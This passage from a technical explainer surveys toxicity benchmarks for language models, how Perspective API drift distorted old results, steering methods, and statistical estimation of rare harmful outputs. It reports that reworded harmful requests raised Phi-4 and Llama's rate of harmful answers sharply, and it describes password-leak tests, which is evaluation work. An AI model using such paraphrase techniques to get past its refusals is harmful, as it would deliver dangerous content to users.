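A toxicity probability of 40% may therefore mean that only 2% of the texts are toxic. Halving that share to 1% lowers the toxicity probability to 22%, but halving the share from 20% to 10% hardly changes it.

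Some prompts are riskier than others, which lowers the toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations is toxic. Surana and colleagues drew one continuation of each harmless prompt from the smallest GPT-2, and about 4.2% of the continuations were toxic. If all prompts were equally risky, the toxicity probability would be 66%. If a tenth of the prompts led to toxic text 33% of the time and the rest 1% of the time, the average would still be 4.2%, but the toxicity probability would be 30%.

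Both toxicity measures rise with the number of samples. For GPT-2 writing without a prompt, the average maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of samples for every method. In the first comparison on this benchmark, Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt from PPLM, fewer than from other methods, because it is slow. PPLM's toxicity probability on harmless prompts was 17%, which looked better than the 23% for finetuning on clean text (DAPT). With 25 continuations, the figure for PPLM could have been as high as 37%.

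### The 2021 comparison

Liu and colleagues drew 25 continuations from every method, and PPLM lost nearly all of its advantage over the untreated model. (They also used a larger GPT-2 and retrained PPLM's classifier to fit it.) They used 10,000 harmless prompts, or 1,000 for PPLM. For a long time, these were the standard results:

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
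|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untreated | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| DExperts' expert, alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

DExperts had the lowest toxicity, and GPT-2 XL assigned its text a much higher probability than GeDi's. Used alone, the expert reduced toxicity only a little, although it was finetuned only on non-toxic comments. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining the expert with the base model and the anti-expert.

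Liu and colleagues also had people compare text from DExperts with text from GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi. They made two pairs of continuations per prompt for each comparison, using 120 prompts and producing 960 pairs in all. Three crowdworkers judged each pair for toxicity, fluency and relevance to the prompt. The workers picked DExperts as less toxic more often than they picked any of the other four, and found it as fluent as GPT-2.

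The lead over GPT-2 was only about 10 percentage points, although toxicity probability fell from 52% to 13%. The judges saw randomly chosen continuations, not the worst of 25. A toxicity probability of 52% can occur when as few as 2.9% of texts are toxic, so most pairs probably contained nothing that Perspective would have flagged.

### New scores beside old ones

Later methods appear to do far better. These rows come from Yidou-Weng and colleagues, who developed LTLA. Like the older TRACE, LTLA steers with a hidden Markov model. Quark is another method based on reinforcement learning.

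| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untreated | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 | 0.85 |

The paper's introduction calls the fall from 0.254 to 0.015 a drop in average toxicity, but the full results show that these figures are toxicity probabilities. If the test used 10,000 prompts, TRACE produced toxic text for about 160 of them and LTLA for about 150, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

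The same table lists the older methods with exactly their 2021 scores, but the untreated model's toxicity probability is now 0.254 instead of 0.520. So DAPT, at 0.360, appears to make GPT-2 more toxic, and PPLM appears to double its toxicity probability.

A change in the scorer explains almost all of this. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, ran the original prompts, unchanged, through Perspective again in February 2023. The number scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper reports 49%.

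The same group also rescored the published continuations of several methods. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Goodtriever*, report the results, along with scores for DExperts from a fresh run. Each cell here gives the average maximum toxicity and then the toxicity probability:

| Method | 2021 scores | Scores in the LTLA table | 2023 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untreated | 0.527, 0.520 | 0.385, 0.254 | 0.39, 0.25 |
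| PPLM | 0.520, 0.518 | 0.520, 0.518 | 0.38, 0.24 |
| DAPT | 0.428, 0.360 | 0.428, 0.360 | 0.27, 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.363, 0.217 | 0.363, 0.217 | 0.24, 0.06 |
| DExperts | 0.314, 0.128 | 0.314, 0.128 | 0.21, 0.02 |

The untreated model's scores in the LTLA table equal those of 2023 when rounded to two decimals. Its perplexity is nearly the same as in 2021, so the text had hardly changed. DAPT helps a good deal when the scoring is consistent.

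This correction also makes the progress since 2021 look smaller. In the LTLA table, DExperts has a toxicity probability more than eight times that of LTLA, but the 2023 figure for DExperts is about 0.02, close to LTLA's 0.015. LTLA still has a clearly lower average maximum toxicity, 0.152 against 0.21. The scores for PPO and Quark also come from earlier papers, so they are probably too high as well. Either method might match LTLA in a fair comparison.

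Pozzobon and colleagues compare their method, Goodtriever, with DExperts on the new scale. Goodtriever replaces the expert and the anti-expert with searches through stored examples of clean and toxic comments. It scored 0.22 and 0.04, about the same as DExperts, and took 43% less time to generate text.

In a replication, Surana and colleagues drew one continuation per prompt from DExperts, found no toxic ones, and said the problem had been completely eliminated. But the 2023 toxicity probability of 2% over 25 continuations is compatible with one toxic text in about 1,200, and a single continuation per prompt could easily miss failures that rare.

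#### What changed in the scorer

The examples that Pozzobon and colleagues collected suggest that Perspective mostly improved. In 2020 it gave a score of 0.87 to a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and 0.78 to "Are you developing an IoT product". By 2023 both scores were close to zero. Another 232 prompts had gone from being rated harmless to being rated toxic, and those with the largest increases mostly contained obscene compound words that the old version had missed. So part of GPT-2's apparent toxicity in 2020 came from Perspective's errors.

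No single conversion factor can correct old results, because the change in scores affected methods differently. Between the 2021 and 2023 scores, the toxicity probability fell by about half for untreated GPT-2 but by three quarters for DAPT. As a result, DAPT's measured reduction in toxicity probability relative to the untreated model rose from 31% to 64%.

Toxicity scores can drift quickly. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs in HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models and was about six months old. On its main toxicity measure, the scores of 13 models changed, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore every text in a comparison at the same time, publish the date, and treat old scores as unusable if the underlying texts are not available.

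Rescoring only the continuations causes another error. Many prompts that counted as toxic in 2020 no longer do, and models produce less toxic text when continuing them. Keeping the old labels leaves these milder prompts in the toxic group, which makes models look safer than they are.

### Perplexities below the base model's

In the LTLA table, PPO's continuations have a perplexity of 14.27, compared with 25.57 for the untreated model. This drop is more likely a side effect of training than a sign of better fluency, which is how lower perplexity is usually interpreted.

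The target distribution σ keeps the relative probabilities that the base model assigns to harmless texts. Since most of GPT-2's continuations are harmless, removing the toxic ones should leave the average perplexity almost unchanged. A large fall means that the model has also shifted probability from unusual harmless texts to predictable ones. PPO's perplexity is 14.27, compared with 25.57 for GPT-2, so a typical 20-token PPO continuation is roughly 100,000 times more probable under the reference model than a typical GPT-2 continuation of the same length.

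Lowering the temperature has a similar effect without any improvement in the writing. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), untreated GPT-2 had a perplexity of 7.66 at a temperature of 1 and 4.13 at 0.1. (These figures are for a different set of prompts, so they are not comparable with the 25.57.)

Yidou-Weng and colleagues suspect that the model has collapsed onto a few safe phrases, but the evidence for this is weaker for PPO than they imply. Its share of distinct word pairs is 0.80, against 0.87 for GPT-2, and its share of distinct triples is 0.84, against 0.86. Either the collapse is mild or much of the repetition is across prompts, which this measure cannot detect.

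Perplexity also depends on the reference model. *Test-Time Detoxification* reports a perplexity of 3.54 for Llama 3.1-8B and 4.28 for Qwen3-4B when a larger model from the same family scores each one. When Qwen3-14B scores both, the order reverses, with Llama at 4.46 and Qwen at 4.09. Perplexities from papers that use different reference models are therefore not comparable.

### Newer models and harder prompts

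*Test-Time Detoxification* avoids mixing old and new scores by running every method again and scoring all the results afresh. Its own method, TIDE, tries small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model and uses their effect on the toxicity score to estimate which direction lowers it. It then moves the numbers in that direction, and repeats the process until Perspective scores the continuation below 0.5 or ten rounds have passed. The main test uses 1,199 especially difficult prompts, with three continuations each at a temperature of 0.1. These are some of the results for GPT-2 Large:

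| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0% | 7.46 |
| Reward-augmented decoding, β = 100 | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

DExperts clearly outperformed the other methods in 2021 but barely helps here, probably because of the low temperature. It can select only from tokens to which the base model already gives a high probability, and at a temperature of 0.1 there is often just one. The ranking of methods on this benchmark therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as on the scorer.

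With 25 continuations sampled per prompt at a temperature of 1, untreated GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 99.1% of the difficult prompts. The base version of Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, did so for 63.7%. Reward-augmented decoding with β = 100 lowered the rate to 22.6% for GPT-2 and 49.2% for Qwen3-4B, and TIDE lowered both to zero.

TIDE's zeros alone are weak evidence, because the method uses Perspective during generation and Perspective also scores the output. Scores from another classifier, Detoxify, are more informative. For GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.1, TIDE had an average maximum toxicity of 0.114, against 0.121 for reward-augmented decoding at a similar perplexity. Perspective's scores were 0.156 and 0.209, so most of TIDE's lead disappeared with Detoxify. On Qwen3-4B, however, TIDE kept a large lead, with 0.091 against 0.237.

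On AttaQ, a set of 1,402 provocative questions, the newer models were not consistently less toxic than GPT-2. Again with three continuations at a temperature of 0.1, the share of questions with a toxic continuation was 10.1% for Llama 3.1-8B, 7.2% for GPT-2, 5.8% for Gemma 2-2B and 1.6% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B produced toxic continuations for about 22 questions, too few to distinguish between good methods.

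Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested LTLA on the image-captioning model Qwen2-VL, using a collection of hateful memes. LTLA lowered the average maximum toxicity from 0.249 to 0.188. (Their table labels these figures as average toxicity and gives a smaller maximum, which is impossible, but the text labels them correctly.) Telling the model to avoid hateful language, without LTLA, lowered the figure to 0.224. Perplexity rose from 2.36 to 3.56 with LTLA and to 2.46 with the instruction alone.

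They also let GPT-2 write 1,000 tokens instead of 20, and LTLA cut the average maximum toxicity from 0.369 to 0.156. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of its input, or little more than 100 tokens. Unless the researchers split the texts before scoring them, nearly nine tenths of each text had no effect on the result. This limit might be one reason why the untreated model's long texts scored no higher than its short ones.

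### Training and grading with the same scorer

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of the papers and to filter the models' training data in 29. They compared it with other toxicity detectors in 83 and used it to study online discussion in 50. The remaining 18 papers were critiques.

Hartmann and colleagues object mainly to circular evaluation, in which the same tool provides the training signal and grades the outcome. For example, Liu and colleagues built DAPT's training data from the 2% of web documents that Perspective rated least toxic, and LTLA steers with a classifier trained on Perspective's scores. Such a method may do well partly because it has learned the scorer's tendencies, including its mistakes.

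Hartmann and colleagues count DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's labels, but Liu and colleagues trained it on comments labelled by human annotators. The comments came from a competition run by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, so DExperts reflects Perspective's definition of toxicity but not its individual errors. This gives LTLA an advantage of unknown size over DExperts on this benchmark. The human judgments from 2021 are useful here because they do not depend on Perspective.

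The scores are also hard to interpret. Gehman and colleagues read a score as the probability that a text is toxic. But according to Jigsaw's own documentation, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, the scale assumes equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of a model's texts are toxic, Bayes' rule gives odds of 9 × 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.18, or a probability of about 16%. A score of 0.5, the usual threshold, would mean a probability of just 2%. The calculation relies on the doubtful assumption that a model's toxic and harmless texts resemble those in Jigsaw's data, but it shows why texts near the threshold are often false alarms.

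### Harm to harmless text

Perspective's mistakes affect some people more than others. Jigsaw itself found in 2018 that an early version rated sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies surveyed by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective too often flags African-American English, writing by and about LGBTQ people, and reclaimed slurs. It also misses much of the indirectly worded hatred directed at minorities.

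Its errors also vary by language. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that it rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

Any method that learns from such scores also makes harmless text less likely. If documents in a dialect are a small part of the training data and are a quarter as likely as others to pass the filter, filtering cuts their share to about a quarter of what it was. Hartmann and colleagues, citing 2021 work by Xu and colleagues, conclude that such filtering leaves models worse at understanding the affected communities and at writing in their language. They cite a 2021 paper by Welbl and colleagues as an example of a developer filtering its training data with Perspective.

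RealToxicityPrompts can't reveal this harm. A model that never mentions gay people avoids having harmless mentions of them wrongly flagged as toxic, so the omission improves its score. Average perplexity hardly helps, because it measures how predictable the model's own text is, not how well the model predicts other people's. A more direct test would compare the model's perplexity on harmless writing by and about minorities before and after steering.

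Toxicity scores also don't penalize unnecessary refusals. A chatbot that refuses to explain how a drug kills cancer cells has failed its user, but the refusal gets an excellent toxicity score. Since the benchmark tests how models continue sentences, not how they answer requests, a developer needs a separate set of harmless requests to measure how often a model refuses them.

### The end of the Perspective API

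Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of the Perspective API. After that, nobody will be able to use it to rescore old continuations or score new methods on the same scale. A researcher who wants to compare a new method with DExperts will have to run both and score their outputs another way.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Developers of new classifiers can use this archive as a fixed reference, but it can't provide scores for new model outputs.

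The obvious replacements for Perspective have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it inherits much of Perspective's definition of toxicity and is a less independent check on TIDE than it first appears. OpenAI's moderation service may change while keeping the same name, as Perspective did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have public weights, so researchers can keep using a fixed version, but their results depend on a written definition of harm that each user supplies. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights reported alongside them. They would use Perspective's archived scores only for comparisons with past results.

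## Measuring rare outputs and distance from the target

A benchmark with 25 continuations per prompt can show that toxic text has become uncommon, but it can't distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million, or show whether a method reached the target σ. Both measurements require estimating a normalizing constant Z. If φ(s) is 1 for bad texts and 0 for all others, Z is the probability of a bad output.

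### What plain sampling costs

The obvious way to estimate a failure rate p is to draw n answers and count the failures. The standard error, as a fraction of p, is

√( (1 − p) / (np) ) ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small

The accuracy of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures observed, which is np on average for n answers and a true rate of p. A standard error of 30% of the true rate requires about 11 failures. That takes about 111,000 answers if the rate is one in 10,000, and 11 million if it is one in a million.

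Tests for rare failures often produce no failures. If each output fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a test without failures rules out only failure rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

Estimates of zero also make it hard to compare estimation methods. Under squared error, an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million rate has almost no error, while measures based on ratios or logarithms become infinite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, which earlier work used, a tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate gives 1.4. Parulekar and Liu tested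 estimates of how often random inputs make a very small model choose a particular token, at rates from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Their own estimator usually had the lowest loss when both kinds of error were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method that tends to guess too high could do better.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model under test, here p0, to get a model q that complies with harmful requests more often. They then draw answers from q and average their importance weights. An answer s has the weight p0(s)/q(s) if a judge calls it harmful, and zero if the judge calls it harmless.

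In the earlier importance sampling example, where all bad texts had the same weight, 100 draws were as accurate as ten million from the base model. Real weights are uneven, so the reduction in samples is smaller. Angell and colleagues report that their method matches the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for rates of around one in 10,000. They tested the method on the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. They also used harmless but leading questions to measure how often two models flattered the user or made up facts. On the leading questions, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviour.

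The evidence is weakest at the lowest rates, where the method would be most useful. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per request. At a rate of one in 10,000, that many samples contain one failure on average, and none more than a third of the time. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this noise. They also excluded requests whose reference value was zero, which distorts the comparison. If a request's true rate is one in 100,000, there is about a 10% chance that its 10,000 samples include a failure. When they do, the reference value is at least ten times too high, so a correct estimate would look far too low.

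### When the weights become unreliable

The ideal related model would write only harmful answers, in the same proportions as p0 does. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single sample would give that rate exactly. Since nobody can sample from this distribution directly, Angell and colleagues search for the altered model closest to it, as measured by the mass-covering divergence.

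A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but they resemble p0's answers less. The weight of an answer is the product of p0/q over its tokens, so small mismatches compound. Suppose the logarithm of p0/q varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 tokens, the log-weight has a standard deviation of 1, and 100 harmful answers are worth only about 37 equally weighted ones. If the standard deviation per token is 0.2, they are worth about two. Angell and colleagues limit the mismatch by mixing in some of p0's predictions and by switching to p0 after a certain number of tokens, after which the ratio for each token is exactly 1.

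In October 2026, Liu and colleagues compared this method with their weighted ensemble, which samples only from the original model ("Reweighting and selecting whole texts"). Llama-3.1-8B answered harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per run. The table below shows the error of the five-run average, measured against 10,000 plain samples. The last column gives the standard error that plain sampling should have with the same number of samples.

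| Type of request | Failure rate | Harmful answers from the related model | Effective number of harmful samples | Error, importance sampling | Error, weighted ensemble | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 5.9 | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 4.7 | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 1.0 | 129% | 26% | 28% |

Large errors are expected with only one to six effective samples. The related model failed only slightly more often than the original on illegal goods, and less often on the other two. Importance sampling can't help under those conditions, so the results are better evidence of a poorly chosen related model than of a flaw in the method. The failures were also common enough that plain sampling did about as well as the weighted ensemble or better.

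A test with toxic stories is more informative because the rate was only 1.24 in 100,000. Each run used 14,336 samples. Of the related model's stories, 45% were toxic, and the effective number of toxic samples was 747, which would correspond to an error of about 4%. The estimates varied far more than that between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000. This is three times the rate itself and more than the 2.9 expected from plain sampling. The effective sample size doesn't show whether a run has missed a whole kind of toxic story. The best versions of the weighted ensemble had a standard deviation of about 2.0 in 100,000, so they needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision.

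Sampling from a related model tuned to one definition of bad text also gives too low an estimate when the definition widens. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate of toxic outputs from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they reused the old samples, importance sampling gave an estimate 58% too low. Estimates from versions of the weighted ensemble guided by the model's hidden states were off by about 2% or less.

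### Risk within one prompt and across prompts

The estimates so far concern many answers to one prompt. An average failure rate of 0.1% over 1,000 prompts could mean that the model fails once in 1,000 answers on every prompt, or that it always fails on one prompt and never on the others. A developer could block a single bad prompt, but blocking prompts would not help if the model occasionally fails on all of them.

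Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly increase the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. The highest of 25 noisy estimates is partly due to chance, but plain sampling showed the same pattern. With 100 answers sampled per prompt, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the original requests and 31% of their worst paraphrases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 11% and 61%.

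They then used the estimated risks to predict the worst case among n unseen prompts. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one new prompt exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Predictions from 30% of the paraphrases closely matched results on the other 70%. But a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides, so this tests predictions for new wordings more than for new requests. The formula also can't predict a risk above the highest one in the test set, because F(τ) is 1 from that point on.

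#### Extrapolating to the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues extrapolate beyond the test set. They turn each prompt's failure probability p into the score −log(−log p), plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, and extend a straight line through them. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts fails once in a million answers, and the riskiest of 1,000 fails once in 10,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line continues, −log p falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the riskiest of 10,000 should fail about once in 460 answers and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

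Tests with requests about dangerous substances used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a low-compute stand-in for harmful answers in general.

The line fails if deployment includes a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test set lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* tries to fix this by changing the model. Training repeatedly splits a set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, uses the test set to forecast the highest risks in the simulated deployment, and adjusts the weights to reduce the forecast's squared error. A model can also become more predictable by becoming riskier. In one run without a safeguard, the model's highest chance of revealing a secret password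 rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version therefore ignores any gradient that would raise a prompt's risk.

In the password task, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training directly for low risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. That task was designed to make the original forecast fail, since 0.32% of its prompts were of a rare adversarial kind and a test set of 44 usually contained none. In a navigation task, this training had no advantage, cutting the error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for training directly for low risk. A version that changes the model much less cut the error by a factor of 3.2 on real toxic prompts.

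The password score covers only the first token of the answer, so a model could in principle lower it by revealing the password later. A check of 8,064 longer answers found no leaks from the trained model, compared with 388 from the original.

#### Reaching a rare event in steps

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured how often artificial prompts cause runaway answers of at least 20,000 tokens. They used greedy decoding with the open models, so only the choice of prompt was random. Their program estimates the rate in steps, using increasing length thresholds. For Qwen3-14B, a tenth of the prompts led to answers of at least 440 tokens. The program generated variations of those prompts, keeping only ones whose answers also reached 440 tokens, and a tenth of the resulting set reached 645. It repeated the process with the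 prompts that reached 645, and 33% of the new set reached 20,000. The estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.33%, from 2,800 answers.

With the same source of prompts, the rates ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a rate of 1.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.03%, though their reasoning settings differed. The prompts are strings of tokens drawn using a model's vocabulary, and using a different model as the source lowered the rate for Nemotron-Nano-9B from 55% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on a common set of prompts, and caution that they are not deployment rates.

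### Bounds on log Z

A low failure rate doesn't show that a method has reached σ. Substituting σ = p0 × φ/Z into the two KL divergences gives

D(q‖σ) = E_q[ log( q(s) / (p0(s) × φ(s)) ) ] + log Z

D(σ‖q) = E_σ[ log( p0(s) × φ(s) / q(s) ) ] − log Z

where q is now the distribution that a steering method produces. A program can estimate both averages from samples, the upper one with texts from q and the lower one with texts from σ. Only log Z is missing.

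Zhao and colleagues (2024) bound log Z from both sides. The average importance weight of K texts from q is an unbiased estimate of Z. Its logarithm is a lower bound on log Z in expectation, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equal overestimate raises it. For an upper bound, they replace one of the K texts with an exact sample from σ, which tends to have a high weight and raises the average enough to make its expected logarithm too high.

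Suppose q assigns probability 0.5 to each of two texts, whose weights are 1.9 and 0.1. Then Z is 1, log Z is 0, and σ assigns the texts probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

| Texts per estimate (K) | Lower bound | True log Z | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.83 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 0 | 0.25 |

For K = 1, the gaps are the two divergences, D(q‖σ) = 0.83 and D(σ‖q) = 0.49. As K grows, both bounds approach the true value. Sequential Monte Carlo gives the same kind of bounds, often with far fewer samples when q is poor.

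The upper bound can also reveal a problem that the effective sample size misses. If q hardly ever produces some kind of text that σ contains, exact samples from σ will sometimes include it, and their very large weights will keep the upper and lower bounds apart. The drawback is that the upper bound requires exact samples. Rejection sampling can supply them for moderately rare targets, but there may be none for the rarest.

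### How close the methods came to σ

Zhao and colleagues used these bounds to compare six methods for finding toxic stories. The target weighted each story from TinyStories-33M by a classifier's probability that it was toxic. Four of the methods learn a lookahead function ψ and use it to choose tokens, and the other two finetune the model.

| Method | D(q‖σ) | D(σ‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 ± 0.05 | 1.07 ± 0.02 |
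| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 ± 0.09 | 1.42 ± 0.03 |
| SIXO | 1.71 ± 0.06 | 1.98 ± 0.04 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 ± 0.26 | 2.00 ± 0.13 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 ± 0.05 | 1.12 ± 0.03 |
| PPO | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.32 ± 0.04 |

PPO came closest to the target as measured by D(q‖σ), the divergence it minimizes, but contrastive learning and the distributional policy gradient came closer as measured by D(σ‖q). This pattern would be expected if PPO underproduces some kinds of toxic story. The problem seems mild, since PPO's D(σ‖q) is only 0.25 higher than that of contrastive learning. If one kind of story made up 10% of the target, producing it about 12 times too rarely would be enough to add that much, and dropping it almost entirely would add much more. The divergence doesn't identify which stories are missing, so someone would still have to read samples to find out.

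The ranking changed with the task. For one-star product reviews, contrastive learning was best in both directions of the divergence, and PPO was worst even in the direction it minimizes, although its results varied widely. For filling in the text before a given ending, exact samples from σ were available for training, and the distributional policy gradient was best in both directions. On that task, D(σ‖q) was 14.1 for PPO and 4.9 for the distributional policy gradient. This gap is much stronger evidence that PPO misses modes than the results on toxic stories are.

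These divergences also reflect lost variety and changes to harmless text, which average toxicity scores miss. But like the KL penalty in finetuning, they barely change in response to rare failures. If a model writes a one-in-a-million bad text ten times too often, D(q‖σ) rises by only about 0.00001, and the smallest uncertainty in the table is 0.01. A developer who wants to know both whether ordinary text is intact and how often the model fails needs a divergence and a separate estimate of the failure rate.

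### What the classifier decides

More efficient sampling gives a more precise estimate of how often the classifier flags a text, including its false alarms. If the classifier catches a share r of bad texts and flags a share f of harmless ones, then

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves this equation for the true rate:

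true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In an example from *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), the true rate is 0.1%, and the classifier flags 90% of unwanted texts (r = 0.9) and 0.1% of harmless ones (f = 0.1%). The measured rate is then 0.19%, and about half of the flagged texts are harmless. The correction recovers the true rate if f is known exactly, but it would give 0.04% if f were estimated as 0.15%, and a negative number if f were estimated as 0.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from texts that people have labelled. But measuring an f of 0.1% to within 10% takes about 100,000 labelled harmless texts, and rarer failures require still more.

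Having people read only the flagged texts takes less work. With importance sampling, they should count each text by its weight. If real failures make up half of the flagged texts' total weight, the estimate should be halved. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge of customer-transaction agents. The judge caught only about a fifth of failure patterns, and on one dataset it flagged nothing. Reweighting can't correct a measured rate of zero, so people would have to read a sample of the texts the judge passed.

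## What separates finetuning from control during generation

Methods that control a model during generation sample from a target distribution built on a fixed base model, and the user reads the result. RePULSe, a finetuning method by Zhao and colleagues, samples from a distribution of bad text that changes with the model, and uses those samples only as training data. Other finetuning can have a fixed target, such as PPO with a KL penalty, which aims at the same σ as many decoding-time methods.

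Finetuning and control during generation are sensitive to different sampling errors. During generation, a user reads any insult that the sampler fails to avoid. RePULSe's second model produces samples for training, so a polite reply written by mistake only wastes a sample. Missing a whole kind of bad text is the more serious error in training.

### Cost, access and changes of rule

| | Control during generation | Finetuning |
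|---|---|---|
| When the developer pays | With every token or answer, plus any training of a helper model | Before release, and again for each new rule |
| Access needed | The model's probabilities, or only its finished answers | Usually the weights |
| Changing the rule | Anything from editing a word list to training a new scorer | Another training run |
| If someone copies the weights | The copy has no protection | The copy has the protection, unless later training weakens it |

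Methods that control generation slow it by very different amounts. For detoxifying GPT-2, Yidou-Weng and colleagues report generation times of 1.14 times the base model's for LTLA, 2 to 3 times for GeDi and DExperts, and 40 times for PPLM. An earlier test of PPLM found a factor of about 270, so these ratios depend heavily on the implementation. LTLA can reuse its model of possible continuations for many different rules, but a new base model requires a new continuation model.

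If finetuning takes as much computation as generating C tokens, and control during generation adds 14% to the computation for each token, then finetuning takes less computation overall after C/0.14 tokens. C can be roughly estimated from *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, in which Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) used a training budget of 800,000 samples of 30 tokens, or 24 million tokens, for the small model Gemma-2B. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so C is at most 96 million, counting both generation and training.

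The break-even point is then about 690 million tokens, or 6.9 million answers of 100 tokens. At its 2025 traffic, ChatGPT would reach that in less than four minutes. A researcher who generates 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts produces only 5 million tokens, and the overhead on those tokens is less than 1% of what finetuning would require.

Finetuning a large chat model costs far more than this, which raises the break-even point in proportion. LTLA's training lowers it, because the developer must subtract that cost from C. If the rule changes every week, finetuning has to reach the break-even point every week. The calculation also assumes that both methods protect equally well.

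### What finetuning leaves in place

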